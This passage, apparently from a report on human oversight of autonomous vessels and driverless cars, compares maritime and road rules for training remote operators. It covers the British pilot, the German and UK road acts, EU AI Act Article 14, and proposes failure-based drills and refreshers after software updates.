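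The 2025 draft listed "failure modes" among the documents operators should know about, alongside manuals and certificates. Under the adopted Code, which omits this useful detail, operators need only know the "type and purpose" of the documentation for autonomous and remote operations. An operator could satisfy that clause by knowing that a list of failures exists, without having read it. The duty to learn each ship's arrangements partly fills the gap, because it covers the documents relevant to emergency duties.

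### The British pilot

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025) is much more specific. The agency regulates ship safety in the UK, and its framework is a voluntary trial. The agency's existing guidance for remotely operated workboats, *MGN 703*, still applies and requires operators to hold the certificates they would need on a crewed vessel. By July 2026 the agency had a list of approved providers, including SeaBot Maritime in Plymouth, for its new *Generic MASS Remote Operator Training Course* (2026).

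The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) divides the training into three phases. Candidates, who must already hold a maritime certificate, first take a course of at least 40 hours. They then spend at least 120 hours on watch in a control centre, over 15 days or more, and complete a book of tasks. A second course of at least 40 hours qualifies them for management. They take updated training every five years.

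The task book, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Training Record Book* (2025), comes closest to requiring system-level understanding. Trainees must map the data network between the control centre and the vessel, identify which functions are automated, autonomous or based on machine learning, and explain which automatic functions respond to failures. They must also recognise when the vessel has entered its fallback state, which the book calls a safe state, and explain what that state does. They must then put the vessel into this state, monitor it there and bring it out again. An experienced operator must sign off each task separately.

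For managers, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Competency Tables* set out how an examiner should judge each skill. The standard for network knowledge is that the operator "correctly maps the key elements of the ROC [remote operations centre] and vessel network", including what each element does. Operators must also recognise when automated sensors are giving the person on watch too little information, and prepare their team for a loss of control during a handover.

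The tables have two weaknesses. First, they accept evidence for nearly every skill from "one or more of" several methods, such as a simulator or an examination. A training provider could therefore test the response to a failing connection only on paper, although separate rules require the provider to choose a suitable method. The 737 pilots who could explain the automatic throttle but failed to disconnect it show why a written test is not enough. Second, many of the standards only require operators to follow the procedure. For example, operators must apply FMEA during a failure, and they pass if they follow it correctly. Since an FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, an operator could pass without having to deal with two failures that interact.

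### The European competence study

In *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) analysed the work on a ferry, a short-sea container ship and a bulk carrier to determine what remote operators of such ships would need to learn. They concluded that operators need almost everything in the existing seafarers' qualifications as well as new skills. Their proposals are not binding, and they caution that too little is known about future demands to write final guidelines.

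The list of skills in *CMOROC Appendix E* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023) puts more weight on judging information than the British tables do. Operators should be able to assess how reliable a sensor's values are and how pieces of information depend on each other, and to keep their situation awareness when some sensors are missing. Senior navigators should interpret errors correctly when one follows from another, and be able to get "quickly into the loop" when they take direct control. The list has separate tables for navigators, engineers and system administrators, so no single person has to know everything. This is sensible, but people in these roles must then practise talking to each other, because a navigator may see the effect of a fault whose cause only the administrator can find.

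The British scheme requires at least 200 hours of training, or five 40-hour weeks, to reach management level, while Jung and colleagues propose 53 weeks. Their basic level takes 15 weeks of courses and 15 weeks of supervised work, and their advanced level adds 15 weeks of courses and 8 of supervised work. Some of the difference may come from the ships each scheme was designed for, since a passenger ferry is harder to run remotely than a small survey boat. There are no published results on how well graduates of either scheme handle failures, so there is no good evidence yet for either length.

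### Road law in Germany and Britain

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, sets binding requirements for both vehicle and operator. Every driverless vehicle must have a technical supervisor who can switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. When the vehicle signals that it needs help, the supervisor must assess its proposed manoeuvre and approve it only if the data allow them to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. They must also respond to messages about the vehicle's condition and contact the passengers if the vehicle enters a fallback state.

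To support these duties, the Act requires the vehicle to propose manoeuvres, supply the data needed to judge them, and signal early enough for the supervisor to decide. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must reject it and enter a fallback state. It must also enter this state if it loses the radio link. German law thus requires vehicles to reject dangerous advice, an ability that American companies describe as a feature of their designs. In both cases, the vehicle can reject only advice that it recognises as dangerous.

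The 2022 regulation accompanying the Act required technical supervisors to have an engineering or similar technical qualification. This ensures some technical knowledge, but an engineering degree does not teach how a particular car responds to a particular command. A separate German regulation has allowed remote driving since 1 December 2025 in a five-year trial. The remote driver has the legal duties of a driver, so the two regimes follow the distinction between assisting a vehicle and driving it.

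Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main responsibility on companies. A car that travels without a responsible person inside must have a licensed operator, a company that must detect and deal with problems during the journey. Ministers still have to set much of the detail in regulations, including what the company's staff must be able to do, and the government has been aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

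The Act also limits how far a company can rely on remote staff for monitoring, the role people perform worst. A vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously if anyone is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A company therefore cannot have people watch its cars, ready to brake, and still present the cars as self-driving.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the UN's vehicle-standards forum scheduled for adoption in June 2026, covers vehicle approval. It relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and on an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. Each country remains responsible for licensing remote operators. An approval authority can still ask what the safety case assumes about operators, and a manufacturer that relies on them to answer correctly should have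 to show how often they do.

### Licences and the United States

California's 2018 rules for testing cars without a driver required remote operators to hold a licence for the type of vehicle. The company had to run a training programme and certify that each operator had completed enough of it to do the job safely, but the company decided how much was enough. Since July 2026, a later state law has also required driverless-car companies to provide a telephone line for emergency services. The blackout in San Francisco showed why that line needs enough people to answer it.

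The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found in 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance. Each company set its own requirements for staff and its own limit on delay. The office argues that a car with nobody aboard needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver.

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to employ remote operators abroad, and the only one where a substantial share had no US driving licence. About half its operators work overseas, and the company requires them to hold a local licence instead. At Motional, a few operators could not get a licence because of a physical disability. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers a US licence a basic requirement because traffic rules differ between countries and the US test shows that a person knows the US rules.

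Remote operators need to know local traffic rules, for example to decide whether a car may pass a school bus, but a driving test is a poor measure of that knowledge. An operator may answer questions about cars in another state, whose rules their own driving test may not have covered. The operator in the Austin school bus case worked in Michigan and so probably held a US licence, but still gave the wrong answer. A short test on the rules of each city served, with pictures like those on the operator's screen, would be more relevant. It would also be fairer to operators who cannot drive for medical reasons but can judge a traffic scene well.

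A driving test also doesn't cover the automation, including which checks a car suspends after an operator tells it to "proceed", how old the operator's picture is, and what happens if nobody replies.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known general law on human oversight. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to:

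- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A control-room supervisor lacks that authority if they can see that a fleet is causing traffic jams across a city but need a director's permission to suspend the service.

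However, Article 14 does not apply directly to most remotely operated machines. The Act, as enacted in 2024, leaves cars, drones and ships' equipment to their own safety laws, and the EU only has to take Article 14 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The article covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas or electricity. It can also cover AI in a medical device, such as a surgical robot, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale.

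Even these systems do not have to comply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives companies time to test whether their overseers can do what the article describes. Reminding them about automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since in the life-support experiments a warning helped much less than seeing the automation fail.

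### A training programme built on failure cases

A company that wants operators to understand the whole system can build its training from its own hazard analysis and incident records. The table lists the main elements of such training and compares them with the two maritime frameworks, which are the most detailed. "Required" means that a framework calls for the element, although the IMO code is non-mandatory and the British code is voluntary.

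| Element | What the operator has to show | IMO code | British pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| System map | What each part does and what depends on it | Understanding of systems and components | Required by name |
| Degraded modes | What the machine can still do safely after a fault | Part of the operational envelope | Required |
| Link loss | What the machine will do alone, and how to regain contact | Fallback state required; drills for emergencies | Required |
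| Handover | Who has control before, during and after | Required | Required |
| Simulator drills | Correct action during failures | Drills required, simulator optional | Drills required, simulator optional |
| Assessment | Performance against a set standard | Evaluation required, method open | Pass or fail, with a time limit for practical tests |
| Refresher after a software update | What has changed, and what to do differently | Not specified | Every five years, not tied to updates |

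**System map.** Suppose a company runs a small unmanned survey boat with a satellite link and a mobile link. The trainee draws the route that video takes from the camera to the screen and the route that a command takes back. The instructor then crosses out one part at a time and asks what stops working, which alarm will appear and what the boat will do. The most valuable question is about a part that two safeguards share. If both links run through the same router, a router failure disables both, and the trainee can see this on the map.

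In the degraded-modes exercise, the instructor introduces problems one at a time, and after each one the trainee decides whether the boat is still within its operational envelope. For example, one camera fails, then fog comes in, then the radar starts to miss small boats. A trainee who judges each problem separately may accept all three, even if together they put the boat outside its envelope. The exercise should also include cases where the right decision is to continue, or trainees will learn to stop the boat whenever anything goes wrong.

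**Link loss.** A realistic drill starts with a partial failure. The video continues but the boat no longer receives commands, so the picture gives no sign of trouble. The trainee has to:

1. notice that the boat has stopped confirming commands;
2. estimate its position, since at 6 knots it covers about 370 metres in two minutes;
3. predict which fallback state it will enter, and when;
4. try the other link and warn nearby vessels;
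5. check the boat's mode after contact returns, before sending any command.

The last step matters because the boat may have changed mode while out of contact, and a command that was harmless before the failure could then have a different effect. Trainees who are relieved to regain contact may be tempted to skip this step.

**Handover.** The person giving up control states the boat's mode, its faults, the state of both links, the current fallback and any command still in progress. The person taking over repeats this back before taking control, then sends a small command to confirm that the boat responds. In training, the instructor can interrupt the transfer halfway, so that each operator believes the other has control. Handing over from a failed console is harder because the outgoing operator may have nothing on the screen to read out. At Nogales, the pilot had to switch consoles under those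 conditions and skipped the checklist.

### Testing competence

In the British framework, a simulator must be able to reproduce a weakening connection, failures at both ends, emergencies and an emergency stop. Exercises should run in real time, and examiners need a pass or fail standard and a time limit. The framework does not specify how to set the time limit, but it should come from the hazard analysis. If the boat will reach rocks three minutes after its steering fails, a trainee who takes four minutes to solve the problem has failed.

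One successful drill is also weak evidence. An operator who mishandles one link failure in five has an 80% chance of passing a single drill, about a 33% chance of passing five different ones in a row, and about an 11% chance of passing ten. A task book with one signature for each task shows only that the operator has done each task once, so a company should repeat the drills for the most dangerous failures. It should also vary them, because an operator who has seen an exercise before may remember the answer without understanding the fault.

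Examiners should ask operators what they expect the machine to do next, as well as recording which buttons they press. A trainee may send the right command for the wrong reason, and will then make a mistake when the circumstances change. Examiners should ask during a pause or just after the exercise, so that the question does not alert the trainee to a problem they had missed.

Companies can base new training exercises on their own records. The IMO code calls for ships to keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct remote commands and automatic decisions. Trainers would have to select useful events before the company deletes the data, and they should include near misses that an operator handled well.

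### Refreshers after software updates

After a software update, what a well-trained operator knows about the machine may no longer be true. The IMO code calls for a new survey of the ship or control centre after a major update that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of its software. The British task book has trainees coordinate updates, keep track of versions and go back to an earlier one if necessary. But neither framework's training requirements include a refresher for operators when an update changes how the machine behaves. A five-year cycle is much too slow for a driverless car whose software may change several times a year.

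Most updates make no difference to the operator, so retraining everyone after each one would waste time. A company can identify the updates that do matter by checking whether any command, timeout, alarm or fallback will now have a different result. Suppose a driverless car used to drive on if nobody answered its request within 30 seconds, but after an update it parks instead. An operator who still expects it to drive on may leave it blocking an ambulance. A change that only makes braking smoother probably needs no more than a note.

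For changes that matter, operators should get a written notice and also practise a case in which the old habit gives the wrong result. They have to do this before working with the new version. If the company updates its fleet in stages, operators will deal with both versions during the same shift, so the screen has to show which one each car is running. Returning to an earlier version needs the same care, because operators who have just learned the new behaviour will again have the wrong expectations.
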